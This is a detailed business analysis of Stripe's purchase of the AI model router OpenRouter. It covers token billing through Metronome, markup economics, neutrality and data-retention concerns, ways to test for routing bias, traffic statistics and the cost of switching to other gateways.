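
OpenRouter joins two Stripe products for selling AI. The larger is Metronome, which Stripe agreed to buy in December 2025 for about $1 billion. Two former Dropbox engineers founded Metronome in 2020, and investors had last valued it at $470 million, according to *Why Stripe bought Metronome* (Asplund, 2025).

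Metronome receives reports of what each customer has used, such as 6,000 tokens processed by a particular model, and calculates what the customer owes. It can process millions of these reports a second and apply credits, spending limits and several prices at once. Stripe's older billing software couldn't handle that many, so companies with heavy usage often did the calculations in their own databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia use Metronome.

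Asplund sees the purchase as part of Stripe's established strategy of selling profitable software on top of payments. For example, Stripe charges a payment fee of about 2.9%, and its subscription software adds about 0.7% of the amount billed. The software also gives customers another reason to stay.

The second product, Token Billing, helps a business charge its customers for tokens. Stripe first offered it with its own small gateway. A developer sent a model request through Stripe, and Stripe counted the tokens, added the developer's markup and sent the invoice. Stripe also connected Token Billing to outside gateways, including OpenRouter, Cloudflare and Vercel. Chipp, a company whose customers build AI agents, began using Stripe's gateway for billing in December 2025. Stripe credits token billing with a 20% rise in Chipp's revenue, though the figure comes from Stripe's marketing.

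Stripe now builds Token Billing on Metronome. Token Billing tracks the prices that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge. Sellers set their own markup and can combine it with a subscription or prepaid credit. Stripe's *Bill for LLM tokens* described the service as a private preview in August, but by November Stripe had opened it to anyone with a Metronome account.

In the old version, Stripe's gateway counted tokens automatically, but in the new one, new customers have to write code that reports their usage to Metronome. OpenRouter already records this usage for every request, so a direct connection to Metronome would be an obvious first joint product.

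### One task from request to payment

Suppose the contract-summary firm starts selling a review that compares a new lease with a customer's older ones. Each review uses $0.10 of tokens and sells for $0.13.

When a customer asks for a review, the app sends the leases to OpenRouter. OpenRouter routes the request, returns the answer and deducts the cost from the firm's credit. The app reports the customer, the model and the number of tokens to Metronome, which adds $0.13 to the customer's bill. At the end of the month, Metronome sends the invoice to Stripe, which collects the money.

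The monthly invoice matters because Stripe's standard card fee includes 30 cents per payment, more than twice the price of a review. If a customer buys 1,000 reviews and pays for them together, the card fee is $4.07 on $130, or about 3%.

| Step | Who does it | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model and provider | OpenRouter | available |
| Report the usage to Metronome | the firm's own code | available, but the firm has to build it |
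| Apply the price and markup | Metronome | available, with automatic prices for three model makers |
| Send the invoice and collect payment | Metronome and Stripe | available |
| Show each task's revenue and cost together | Stripe and OpenRouter | stated aim, no product named |
| Choose a model by what the task earns | Stripe and OpenRouter | possible later step, no product named |

The automatic prices are less useful to OpenRouter's customers than to others, because OpenRouter's customers mostly use open-weight models, usually from makers whose prices Stripe doesn't track. Customers have to enter those prices themselves.

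The firm may also enter the wrong prices, because the cost depends on which provider answers. If it bills $1.30 per million tokens, based on a cost of $1 plus a 30% markup, it loses 70 cents per million whenever OpenRouter uses a provider that charges $2. OpenRouter knows which provider answered and what it charged. If OpenRouter passed that cost to Metronome, the firm could base its markup on what it paid.

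A gateway can share such information with Stripe without belonging to it. Vercel's *Stripe Usage-Based Billing with AI Gateway* (2026) describes how the company's gateway reports tokens to Stripe's older billing system after each successful answer, with separate counts for text read, text written and use of the cache. The gateway doesn't report to Metronome, however, so Vercel's customers also have to build that connection themselves.

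### Who keeps the saving

Now suppose the firm finds that a model costing $0.02 per review can do half of the reviews just as well. The average cost falls from $0.10 to $0.06:

(0.5 × $0.10) + (0.5 × $0.02) = $0.06

The effect of the 4-cent saving depends on how the firm sets its price. If it keeps charging $0.13 per review, its profit rises from $0.03 to $0.07. If it charges cost plus 30%, the example markup in TechCrunch's *Stripe Wants to Turn Your AI Costs Into a Profit Center*, the price falls to $0.078 and the profit to $0.018.

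| Pricing | Price | Firm's profit | Customer saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before routing | $0.130 | $0.030 | – |
| Fixed price | $0.130 | $0.070 | nothing |
| Cost plus 30% | $0.078 | $0.018 | $0.052 |
| Cost plus 3 cents | $0.090 | $0.030 | $0.040 |
| Saving split equally | $0.110 | $0.050 | $0.020 |

These figures exclude Stripe's and OpenRouter's fees. Under cost plus 30%, the customer's bill falls by more than the firm's token costs, because the markup shrinks too. The firm would have to sell 67% more reviews to earn its old profit. A business that bills this way therefore has little reason to look for cheaper models, unless its lower price attracts many more customers.

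A percentage markup works better for the firm when costs rise. If the cost of tokens for a review rose to $0.15, the firm would lose 2 cents per review at the fixed price but earn 4.5 cents at cost plus 30%. Stripe presents automatic price changes as a defence against the risks of both rising and falling costs, since a business that keeps its prices high after costs fall may lose customers to a competitor.

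That competition would probably decide who keeps the saving in the long run. Any rival can use the same router and the same cheap model, so if customers can easily switch, the firm may have to cut its fixed price too. It can keep more of the saving if it has something that customers value and rivals can't easily copy, such as the old leases those customers have already uploaded.

Stripe earns less per review after routing. On 1,000 reviews, OpenRouter's 5.5% fee and Stripe's 2.9% payment fee, excluding the 30-cent charge, total about $9.27 before routing. After routing, they total $7.07 if the firm keeps its price and $5.56 if it charges cost plus 30%. To collect the same fees as before, Stripe would need the firm to sell 31% more reviews in the first case and 67% more in the second. Stripe could also gain if the savings attract business that customers would otherwise have taken elsewhere.

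### Other reasons to buy a router

Analysts mostly point to the access OpenRouter gives Stripe to buyers of AI. Stripe already served the sellers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Forrester says OpenRouter puts Stripe on both ends of the same transaction. Martin Reynolds of the software company Harness told Payments Dive that companies were adding a layer of controls over which models they use and what they spend. Even a tiny fee on each request in that layer can add up to a lot over millions of requests.

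Stripe was probably paying mainly for OpenRouter's existing users and traffic. It could have built a router itself, since the software is evidently not that hard to produce. More than ten companies launched one within a few weeks that summer, according to OpenRouter's investors at Menlo Ventures. Ramp, which manages companies' expenses, opened its own to all customers within hours of Stripe's announcement and made it free through 2026.

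Another reason, given by OpenRouter's founders, is fraud prevention. Suppose someone buys $100 of credit with a stolen card and spends it before the card's owner notices. OpenRouter has to refund the card payment but still owes the providers $100. It earns $5.50 on a legitimate $100 purchase, so it needs more than 18 of them to make up the loss. Stripe's fraud software, Radar, already guards against this kind of theft at many of the largest AI companies. But those companies use it as ordinary customers, and OpenRouter could have done the same.

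Stripe also wants to handle payments between machines. Cards are impractical for an agent buying a single answer for a few cents, because the fee would exceed the price. Stripe's Machine Payments Protocol lets agents pay in stablecoins instead. OpenRouter already sells inference this way, according to Fintech Brain Food. Will Gaybrick, a Stripe executive quoted by Casado, wants it to be as easy to move between tokens and dollars as between dollars and euros.

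That comparison goes too far. A traveller can change leftover euros back into dollars, but the contract-summary firm can't resell tokens it has already used to produce a summary. Mike Ni, quoted in Constellation Research's *Stripe buys OpenRouter* (2026), also objects that "tokens aren't payments", because models won't become interchangeable. Ni still thinks the deal suits Stripe, which is used to measuring transactions and hiding their complexity from developers.

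### Growth beyond card fees

At its standard rate, OpenRouter keeps 5.5% of the money that passes through it, compared with about 0.36% for Stripe. Fintech Brain Food adds a 5% fee on tokens to a 2.5% fee on payments and concludes that Stripe now has a 7.5% take rate on AI.

This overstates the gain, because the two fees apply to different amounts. On the lease review before routing, the fees are 5% of the $0.10 token cost and 2.5% of the $0.13 price, which together equal 6.3% of the price. For a firm that spends only a quarter of its revenue on tokens, the fees would total about 3.8% of revenue. And Stripe collects both fees only from companies that use both services.

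The acquisition has little immediate effect on Stripe's revenue, which PYMNTS's *Stripe Harnesses AI Billing Deals to Diversify Payments Empire* (2026) puts at $6.8 billion. If Stripe kept growing at the 41% rate it reported for the first half of 2026, it would add about $2.8 billion in revenue in a year, 20 times OpenRouter's annualised revenue in July. For OpenRouter to matter to Stripe's growth, it must keep growing much faster than the rest of the company. Stripe told investors that OpenRouter's token volume had grown 9% a week since the start of the year, doubling about every eight weeks.

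Buying PayPal would have expanded Stripe's business in a more traditional direction. PayPal could have strengthened Link, Stripe's digital wallet for shoppers, and given Stripe a payment button with wider international reach, according to EMARKETER's *Stripe gives up on $50 billion PayPal acquisition*. Stripe and Advent offered $60.50 a share, which PayPal thought was too low. They dropped the bid on 27 August, eight days after Stripe announced the OpenRouter deal.

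Axios' *Why the PayPal takeover fell apart* (2026) described new talks as possible, but none seem to have followed. Stripe pursued PayPal and OpenRouter at the same time, so OpenRouter was not a substitute for PayPal. But without PayPal, Stripe's plans to grow through acquisitions depend more on AI and stablecoins.

### Would a partnership have been enough?

Stripe had many of these advantages before the acquisition. As OpenRouter's payments provider, it already earned fees when customers bought credit. Owning OpenRouter doesn't increase those fees, which one part of the group now pays to another. The companies had also connected OpenRouter to Token Billing, and OpenRouter could have used Radar or sent its usage records to Metronome under an ordinary contract.

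Fintech Brain Food suggests that the billing arrangement also helped Stripe by letting it see OpenRouter's revenue while it negotiated. That access may have helped Stripe notice OpenRouter's growth before other buyers did, but it was probably less useful for settling the price, because any serious buyer examines a company's accounts before signing.

Owning OpenRouter gives Stripe the company's profits and control over what it builds and charges, which a partnership would not have done. Stripe can have OpenRouter's engineers work on a connection to Metronome even if it brings OpenRouter little revenue. It can also lower the routing fee to win customers for its other products. Ownership also prevents a rival from buying OpenRouter and directing its customers to a competing payment service, which was a real possibility if Databricks and other technology companies were as interested as reports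 suggested.

Ownership also makes some of Stripe's other partnerships harder. Vercel and Cloudflare connected their gateways to Stripe's billing when Stripe was mainly a supplier, but they now compete with a company that Stripe owns. They may be slower to connect to Metronome, and Stripe has less reason to help them.

These benefits would have to be large to make up for a weak return from OpenRouter itself. At Cursor's multiple, Stripe would have overpaid by $4.4 billion. To make that up, its other products would need about $350 million of extra revenue a year, again assuming a 50% margin and a valuation of 25 times operating profit. If Stripe earned its usual 0.36% on payments, it would need to process nearly $100 billion more, about 40 times what OpenRouter's customers were spending on inference in July. At the 0.7% it charges for subscription software, it would need to bill about $50 billion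 more.

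## Can OpenRouter stay neutral under Stripe?

OpenRouter probably has little reason to favour one model maker over another, because Stripe doesn't sell its own model. OpenRouter's defaults deserve more suspicion, since it earns more when customers spend more. In both cases, customers largely have to trust OpenRouter, because its contracts commit it to much less than its public promise does.

### What OpenRouter promised

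In its 19 August post, OpenRouter wrote that it exists to give users "every model on equal footing". It said this commitment "doesn't bend to any model, any provider, or any parent company", and that routing would still depend only on "what's best for you, the user". Stripe Japan also called OpenRouter neutral when it announced the completed purchase in November, but added no guarantee.

Neutrality can mean at least three things here:

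- **Equal access:** every maker's model can appear on OpenRouter on the same terms.
- **No paid preference:** nobody can buy a better place in the routing or the rankings.
- **Defaults that serve the customer:** if the contract-summary firm leaves its settings alone, OpenRouter makes the choice that suits the firm, even when another would earn OpenRouter more.

Only the August post supports equal access. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) lets the company add or remove models at any time. The *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026), which large customers sign, doesn't guarantee that any model will be available. OpenRouter needs some of this freedom, because a maker can withdraw its model or refuse customers in certain countries. But the same clauses would let OpenRouter drop a model for Stripe's convenience.

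Enterprise customers have some indirect protection against paid preference and self-serving defaults. OpenRouter warrants to them that the service will work as its documentation describes, and the documentation explains how routing works. If OpenRouter secretly sent a provider extra requests in return for money, an enterprise customer could report a breach, and OpenRouter would have to correct it. If it couldn't do so within 60 days, the customer could cancel and recover the unused part of its prepaid fees, but not what it had overpaid. OpenRouter can also rewrite the documentation, and the customer can't rely on the August post because the agreement excludes promises made outside it.

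| Meaning | August post | Published rule | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access | promised | none | OpenRouter may remove models |
| No paid preference | implied | routing criteria that don't include payments to OpenRouter | indirect, for enterprise customers |
| Defaults that serve the customer | promised | an outline of the default | indirect, for enterprise customers |

A public promise still has some legal force because US law bans deceptive commercial claims, but a regulator would first need evidence that OpenRouter had broken the promise.

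State of AI's *OpenRouter Was Never Neutral* (2026) argues that customers never had a way to check whether routing was neutral. It found no sign of bias, but also no audit, no published routing weights and no contractual commitment. This slightly overstates the case, because when the article appeared, anyone could work out providers' shares from their prices, and enterprise customers already had the warranty. The criticism has become stronger since October, when OpenRouter replaced its price-based routing rule.

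### Who might want a biased router?

Stripe's customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, and it says it serves the vast majority of companies developing and building with AI. Forrester points out that OpenRouter can influence which providers receive work, so a large model maker might ask Stripe for favourable routing. Suppose the maker collects $20 billion a year through Stripe. At Stripe's average rate of about 0.36%, the account would bring in $72 million, roughly half of OpenRouter's annualised revenue in July. If the maker threatened to move its account, Stripe would have to take the threat seriously.

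However, the maker's competitors are Stripe customers too, and Stripe could lose their business if it favoured one maker. Stripe also has little room to steer developers towards a maker's models, because they choose the model themselves for almost all of OpenRouter's tokens. It could do more for a maker by choosing the provider, for example by sending requests for Claude to Anthropic instead of Amazon, or through OpenRouter's public rankings.

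OpenRouter also had conflicts of interest before the sale. Its shareholders included Alphabet's growth fund, Nvidia's venture arm and Menlo Ventures, a major investor in Anthropic. This makes it hard to accept State of AI's view that the old shareholders didn't care which model won, although there is no evidence that any of them interfered.

The sale has probably weakened those conflicts, because any investors paid in Stripe shares now own a much smaller percentage of a much larger company. But OpenRouter now has one owner that can change its routing without persuading anyone else.

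Governments may be a bigger threat to equal access than Stripe's customers. Chinese models account for more than half of OpenRouter's use. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese firms whose models showed traces of American ones, according to State of AI. He also suggested making American companies tell customers when they use Chinese models. OpenRouter would have to obey sanctions under any owner, but State of AI warns that a single large American company handling this traffic is an obvious target for government pressure.

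### The incentive in the fee

OpenRouter charges a percentage of what customers spend, so its standard fee falls from $5.50 to $2.20 when better routing cuts a $100 bill to $40. A competitor, OrcaRouter, argues that a router is independent only if it earns nothing from its customers' spending. State of AI calls this argument marketing but agrees with it.

The usual reply is that a router caught wasting its customers' money would lose them. How much that threat deters OpenRouter depends on how much it could gain. If biased defaults raised everyone's spending by a fraction g, OpenRouter would come out behind only if it lost more than this share of customers, measured by spending:

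g ÷ (1 + g)

If bills rose by 10%, OpenRouter could lose about 9% of its customers before earning less. If they rose from $40 to $100, it could lose 60%. But customers would surely notice a bill that large, and most could find a cheaper model themselves. A bias of 5% or 10% is more plausible because it is much harder to see.

OpenRouter's new provider default made answers faster but raised the average cost per request, and with it OpenRouter's fee, by 6.0%. A customer couldn't tell from the bill alone whether the change had improved the service or just made it more profitable for OpenRouter. The new Auto Router also costs more per task by default. OpenRouter introduced both before Stripe announced that it had completed the purchase, so they are poor evidence of Stripe's influence.

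Private discounts could give OpenRouter a stronger incentive to favor some providers, because it would earn more on requests sent to a provider whose discount it kept. There seems to be no evidence that it routes requests for this reason. Discounts it passes on, such as the August offer on GPT-5.6 Sol, are less of a concern because customers can see them and keep the savings.

Customers can avoid much of the fee conflict by using their own API keys from model providers, because OpenRouter then charges its percentage only above a monthly allowance. Under OpenRouter's enterprise agreement, customers that exceed their limit pay a flat monthly fee, so OpenRouter has no direct reason to make them spend more.

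### What OpenRouter records and keeps

When the contract-summary firm sends a lease, OpenRouter keeps a record of the request but by default doesn't store the lease or the summary. OpenRouter's data page lists several exceptions, and *OpenRouter Privacy Policy*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists uploaded files as another.

| What OpenRouter may keep | When | What the customer can do |
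|---|---|---|
| Token counts, timing and similar details | every request | no way to turn this off |
| Prompts and answers for the customer's own logs | if the customer turns this on | leave it off |
| Prompts and answers for OpenRouter's use | if the customer turns this on, for a 1% discount | leave it off |
| Suspected child sexual abuse material | if automatic screening flags it | no way to turn this off |
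| Prompts and answers sent to "Safety Retention" services | any such request, to prevent abuse | allow only providers with zero data retention |
| Uploaded files | until the customer deletes them or closes the account | delete them |

Customers can also exclude providers that store their text or train on it, but OpenRouter relies on the providers' stated policies and doesn't guarantee that providers follow them.

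It is unclear whether customers can have their usage records deleted. According to OpenRouter's support pages, activity logs cannot be deleted, but its *Data Processing Agreement* commits it to deleting customer data within 30 business days of a request. The enterprise contract defines customer data to include tokens used and models chosen, so an enterprise customer would have a good argument for having those records deleted.

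The 1% discount is small for what the customer gives up. If the firm summarises 10,000 leases at 2.55 cents each, it saves $2.55. In return, OpenRouter receives a permanent licence to use the text, including the right to sell it in anonymised form, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The terms define anonymised text as text that OpenRouter doesn't connect with the customer or its account, so an anonymised lease could still contain the tenant's name and address.

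OpenRouter says it has never sold or licensed prompt data. But the licence it holds is irrevocable, so the firm couldn't withdraw it for old leases by changing the setting later, and Stripe now controls OpenRouter.

OpenRouter also sorts a small sample of prompts by subject for its public rankings, without storing which customer sent them. Every customer agrees to this by using the service. Journalists, investors and members of Congress have relied on the rankings as evidence of which models businesses use. State of AI cites a CNBC finding that Chinese models' share of the tokens US companies sent through OpenRouter peaked at 46%. Their share of companies or spending can differ from their share of tokens, because cheap models often do long, repetitive jobs.

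State of AI warns that Stripe now has a commercial interest in what OpenRouter publishes and when. OpenRouter might, for example, delay a chart that showed a large Stripe customer losing users. State of AI doesn't expect Stripe to falsify the rankings.

### What Stripe could see

OpenRouter's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allowed the company to share users' personal data with affiliates, and Stripe became an affiliate when it took control. ConductAtlas' summaries of later changes don't mention this clause being removed. The data processing agreement sets stricter rules for personal data inside customers' requests. OpenRouter may use affiliates as subcontractors, but it must bind them to similar protections and stop them from using the data for any other purpose. Enterprise contracts also make customers' data confidential.

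Stripe could learn a lot without reading any prompts. Forrester expects OpenRouter and Metronome together to show it which models customers use, for what work and at what cost. If the contract-summary firm uses both services, Stripe's billing records include the firm's revenue from lease reviews and OpenRouter's include its spending on tokens, so Stripe could work out the firm's margin.

The firm may want that. It would be less pleased if Stripe used the firm's margin to decide whether to lend to it, or used many firms' records to tell a model maker where it was losing business. There is no evidence that Stripe has done either.

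There is no clear sign that Stripe changed OpenRouter's data rules in its first weeks as owner. The data processing agreement of 26 August and the one posted on 27 November have the same wording on liability and sending data abroad. The November agreement requires at least 30 days' notice of most material changes. ConductAtlas last captured the privacy policy on 21 October, too early to show any change under Stripe.

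In December 2025, OpenRouter's *Data Collection* page stated that the company stored no prompts unless the customer opted in, and added, "It's as simple as that." By December 2026, the page included the exceptions for abuse material and safety. At least part of this change began before the sale closed, because OpenRouter had added rules on reporting child abuse material to its terms by 1 September, according to ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026).

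### How developers reacted

The announcement about OpenRouter received 621 votes on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, within seven hours. Many comments praised the product. Users liked having one key for many models, setting a budget for each key, and seeing the cost of every request. One long-time customer hoped Stripe would be a "good custodian". Others thought Stripe's experience with complicated payment systems would suit OpenRouter.

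Critics mostly worried about consolidation and privacy. One satisfied user wrote that corporate consolidation is never good for consumers, and another, a customer of both companies, expected to end up paying for the deal. A third compared OpenRouter's power over providers to stepping on their air hose. A fourth thought OpenRouter's emphasis on doing what was best for users suggested the opposite, since an honest service wouldn't need to stress it.

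Several comments were about OpenRouter's default routing, which then favoured cheap providers. One user guessed that 99% of customers never change the defaults. Another had hesitated to use OpenRouter because it sees customers' prompts, and objected that the cheaper providers were the ones that stored data or trained on it. That user restricted requests to trusted providers and was happy with the result.

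These comments come from people who chose to post within hours of the news, so they don't measure opinion among OpenRouter's millions of users. They also predate Stripe's ownership. The complaint about defaults is still useful, because customers who never change the settings depend most on OpenRouter's neutrality.

### How an outsider could detect bias

OpenRouter reports how it routed each request and what the request cost, so customers can test whether its routing is neutral. The easiest test is to choose a model with several providers, sort them by price and send 1,000 short requests. Nearly all the answers should come from the cheapest provider, and any that don't should coincide with failures or limits on that provider's service.

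Under the old default, a tester could also have compared the providers' shares with the published formula. If three providers charged $1, $2 and $3, the $2 provider should get about 184 of 1,000 requests. Chance would usually move that count by no more than 24 either way, so a count of 250 would be strong evidence that something other than the formula was affecting the routing. With only 100 requests, a count of 25 instead of the expected 18 could easily be due to chance.

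The requests shouldn't be identical, because OpenRouter might treat repeated text as one conversation and keep sending it to the same provider. A tester should start a new session for each request, change an unimportant word and spread the requests over several days. Otherwise, 1,000 requests might reflect only a few routing decisions.

The new default is harder to test because nobody outside OpenRouter knows what value the company puts on a second of waiting. A tester can still send requests directly to each provider through OpenRouter and measure price, speed and failures. Suppose provider A charges 1 cent per request, takes two seconds and gives a usable answer 99% of the time, while provider B charges 1.2 cents, takes three seconds and succeeds 96% of the time. A is cheaper, faster and more reliable, so if the default keeps sending requests to B, no value placed on time can explain it,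 and OpenRouter should have to give another reason.

Most comparisons won't be so clear, because one provider will be cheaper and another faster. With results for many models, a tester could estimate the trade-off between price and speed that best explains OpenRouter's choices, then look for providers that receive far more requests than that trade-off predicts. It would be hard to show that Stripe was the reason, since so many AI companies are its customers. A sudden rise in one provider's share of requests after it signed a deal with Stripe would be more convincing, provided that its price and performance hadn't changed.

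For the Auto Router, a tester could run the same graded questions every month and track which mistakes it makes. A router designed to raise fees would mostly choose models that are too expensive, while one that is just bad at judging difficulty should also sometimes choose models that are too weak. Poor results alone wouldn't prove bias, since earlier versions did worse than a coin flip before Stripe bought the company.

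OpenRouter's contracts could discourage such tests. The enterprise agreement prohibits customers from trying to discover the service's algorithms, and OpenRouter can end the agreement immediately if they do. The standard terms ban automated copying of information from the service, but their ban on reverse engineering covers only source code. The standard terms probably allow customers to count the answers to their own requests, but an enterprise customer would be safer asking first. Customers' right to an annual audit doesn't help, because it covers only the handling of personal data.

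Outsiders can't recalculate the rankings because only OpenRouter has the full usage records, but they can compare its trends with those of other gateways. Vercel, for example, recorded a roughly 27-fold rise in daily tokens for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in its first full week. If a model's usage rose that quickly elsewhere but barely changed on OpenRouter, the cause might be a different mix of customers or a change in how OpenRouter counts. An independent auditor with access to the records could determine the cause.

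## How far do customers and model makers depend on OpenRouter?

Most customers could leave OpenRouter within days because other services sell the same models and accept requests in much the same format. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to get only a small part of their revenue through it. OpenRouter probably matters more to new and Chinese model makers, which use it to reach foreign developers, and to small firms that use many models at once.

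### How much traffic OpenRouter handles

OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, or about 30 trillion a day, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That was 29 times as many as a year earlier. Figures for the months in between come from DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨调用量整体大涨24%，神秘模型Ox Alpha空降榜首* (2026) and Eastmoney's *中国大模型狂揽Token消耗量65% 机构解读反超美国原因* (2026), which summarises research by the brokerage CLSA.

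| Week | Tokens in the week | Average per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 24 November 2025 | 7.2 trillion | 1.0 trillion | Yicai Global |
| Early January 2026 | 6.4 trillion | 0.9 trillion | DoNews |
| May 2026 | 25 trillion | 3.6 trillion | OpenRouter |
| To 23 August 2026 | 93.4 trillion | 13.3 trillion | DoNews |
| Late September 2026 | 146 trillion | 20.9 trillion | Eastmoney |
| To 22 November 2026 | 210 trillion | 30.0 trillion | Yicai Global |

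Growth has slowed since the summer. Volume rose 3.7-fold in the three months before late August and 2.2-fold in the three months after.

The best comparison with other companies is a year old. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), an Andreessen Horowitz post, put OpenRouter at more than 1 trillion tokens a day in late November 2025 and OpenAI's entire API at about 8.6 trillion. Google told investors in October 2025 that its models were processing 7 billion tokens a minute for API customers, or about 10 trillion a day. Google's total across all its products was about 43 trillion a day. OpenRouter was therefore handling roughly a tenth as many tokens as either company's API. It has probably grown faster than both since then.

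Token counts are a poor measure of size, though. Models split text differently, so the same lease may be 6,000 tokens for one model and 7,500 for another. Many tokens are also repeats of text the model has already read, so asking ten questions about a 6,000-token lease adds at least 60,000 tokens to OpenRouter's count. Google's total includes the AI answers in its search results, which aren't sold by the token.

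Free models inflate OpenRouter's token count too. Weekly volume rose by 18.1 trillion tokens in the week to 23 August, and nearly 60% of the increase came from Ox Alpha, an anonymous maker's free model that had been available for three days. Based on the estimates in Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), providers that charged nothing handled about 28% of all tokens on 26 August.

Customers' spending is a better measure, and it has grown far less. According to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), paid tokens rose 44-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, but spending rose only 7.6-fold because the average price fell by 83%. In the latest four weeks, paid tokens rose 39% but spending hardly changed. CLSA's figures imply similar growth in spending, about 5.4-fold from January to September.

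This is a warning for Stripe, because OpenRouter's fee is a percentage of spending. Asplund estimated revenue at $19 million a year for the end of 2025. If it then grew in proportion to spending, it was about $145 million a year in mid-November, barely more than in July. Growth may have stalled in the autumn, or one of the revenue estimates may be wrong. The spending figures also leave out customers who use their own keys.

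Estimates of total spending through OpenRouter vary widely. CLSA put it at more than $1.5 billion a year in late September, while July's reported revenue implies about $2.5 billion. Vantage's estimates for 27 November imply $9.2 billion a year, which would earn OpenRouter about $500 million a year at its standard fee. That is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Vantage also gives two different estimates of OpenAI's sales through OpenRouter that day, $6.7 million and $4.6 million. Its figures are probably more useful for comparing providers than for measuring total spending.

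### Which models customers use, and for what

The most detailed study of OpenRouter's traffic comes from its own staff and its investor Andreessen Horowitz. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. It is separate from the publication State of AI, which criticised OpenRouter's claim to neutrality. OpenRouter ran the beginning of about 0.25% of prompts through Google's text classifier and gave the researchers the resulting categories but none of the prompts.

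Programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and the average answer from 150 to 400. Role-play, which includes games and interactive fiction, made up about 52% of the tokens on open-weight models. Aubakirova and colleagues think these models suit fiction because they often have looser content filters. Looser filters were also one of the reasons Atallah started OpenRouter.

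Open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Chinese ones averaged 13% over the year and came close to 30% in their best weeks. In 2026 Chinese models overtook American ones, as CLSA's figures show:

| Makers | Tokens, January | Tokens, September | Spending, January | Spending, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 65% | 31% | 94% | 70% |
| Chinese | 22% | 65% | 6% | 30% |

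In September, the average token on a Chinese model cost about a fifth as much as one on an American model, so Chinese makers could have twice as many tokens as American makers but less than half the sales.

In the latest count, for the week to 22 November, six of the nine most used models were Chinese, and they handled 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens (53%). The full Chinese share is higher, because this leaves out Chinese models below ninth place. By early December, seven of the top ten models were Chinese, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, handled more tokens in a week than the other nine combined.

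Most of these Chinese models are open-weight, but some open-weight models come from other countries. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was ninth in the same ranking, is American.

### Why this isn't the whole market

OpenRouter's rankings don't count model use when customers buy access directly from model makers or cloud companies, run models on their own computers, or use apps such as ChatGPT. The customers they do cover are unusual, because a company that keeps looking for cheaper models has much more reason to pay for a gateway than one that uses only Claude.

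*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenRouter's customers as mainly app developers and disproportionately young companies. YipitData (2026), which analyses companies' spending, found that OpenRouter's users moved to cheap models much faster than other customers. More than half of OpenRouter's use comes from outside the United States.

OpenRouter's data can also understate the use of some models. Small open-weight models lost share on OpenRouter in 2025, but Aubakirova and colleagues point out that these are the models people most often run themselves. Their total use may have risen.

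OpenRouter's data are therefore good evidence of which models price-conscious developers try and how quickly they switch. Chinese models' 65% share of tokens on OpenRouter doesn't mean they have close to 65% of the world market.

### What it takes to leave

Many gateways accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced. If the contract-summary firm wants to move to one of them, it can start by changing the web address its app calls and the key it sends, which takes minutes.

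The firm then has to check its model names. OpenRouter uses the name "anthropic/claude-opus-5.5" for one model, and another service may use a different name. The firm has to check its settings more carefully, because if it has set OpenRouter to avoid providers that store text, a new gateway might ignore that setting without returning an error and send leases to a provider that keeps them.

The firm also has to set new spending limits, save any usage records it needs for its own invoices and use up its prepaid credit. Providers run the same open-weight model differently, so it should test the new service on a few hundred old leases before moving its customers. If it stops using gateways altogether, it also has to write its own failover code and open an account with each provider.

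A firm with one model and one app could probably do all this in a day or two. Several kinds of customer would find it harder:

- A company that uses the Auto Router or Fusion has to find a similar product or choose its own models.
- A large company may have an annual commitment to OpenRouter, and its lawyers and security staff would have to approve a replacement.
- Some software lets users connect their own OpenRouter accounts. Its developers can add another gateway, but they can't move the users' accounts for them.
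- A small developer who uses models from ten makers may not want ten bills, even if each one is slightly lower.

Most firms don't seem to need so many models. Demirer and colleagues also studied companies that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. In a typical month of mid-2025, just over half used only one model. Most of the others did more than 90% of their work on a single model, which suggests they were testing the rest. Azure offers fewer models than OpenRouter, so its customers may be less inclined to mix them.

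Customers can also become attached to a model. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped each model's users by the month they first used it and tracked how many stayed. About 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, a much higher share than in later groups. The researchers' explanation is that customers build the first model that solves their problem into their systems, so a later model has to be much better to replace it. Such a customer depends more on Anthropic than on OpenRouter, since it can buy the same model elsewhere.

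Stripe could make leaving OpenRouter harder. If OpenRouter starts sending each request's cost to Metronome, the contract-summary firm might base its customers' bills on those records. Switching away would then mean replacing part of its billing system as well as its gateway.

### Where customers could go

| Option | Example | Cost on top of the model's price | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | – | 5.5% or 8%; less with the customer's own keys | another company handles the text |
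| Direct accounts | OpenAI, Anthropic | none | a separate account and integration for each maker |
| Cloud platform | Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex | usually none | fewer models |
| Self-hosted software | LiteLLM | free software, but the customer pays for servers and staff | the customer has to maintain and secure it |
| Web platform's gateway | Vercel | none | another company handles the text |
| Spending manager's router | Ramp's Router.com | free through 2026 | short record, unknown later price |

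A direct account makes sense for the contract-summary firm if it settles on one or two models. Large buyers can often negotiate discounts too. A cloud platform suits a company that already keeps its data there, because it can use the same contract and access controls. Eastmoney reports that Amazon has also begun to offer some of the Chinese models that made OpenRouter attractive, including Z.ai's GLM 5.3.

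LiteLLM gives a company full control over its routing rules, and Marks thinks this is one reason large companies choose it. But self-hosting has risks, and Asplund reports that a security breach at LiteLLM in March 2026 increased demand for gateways that a trusted company runs. Kong sells gateways that companies can run behind their own firewalls.

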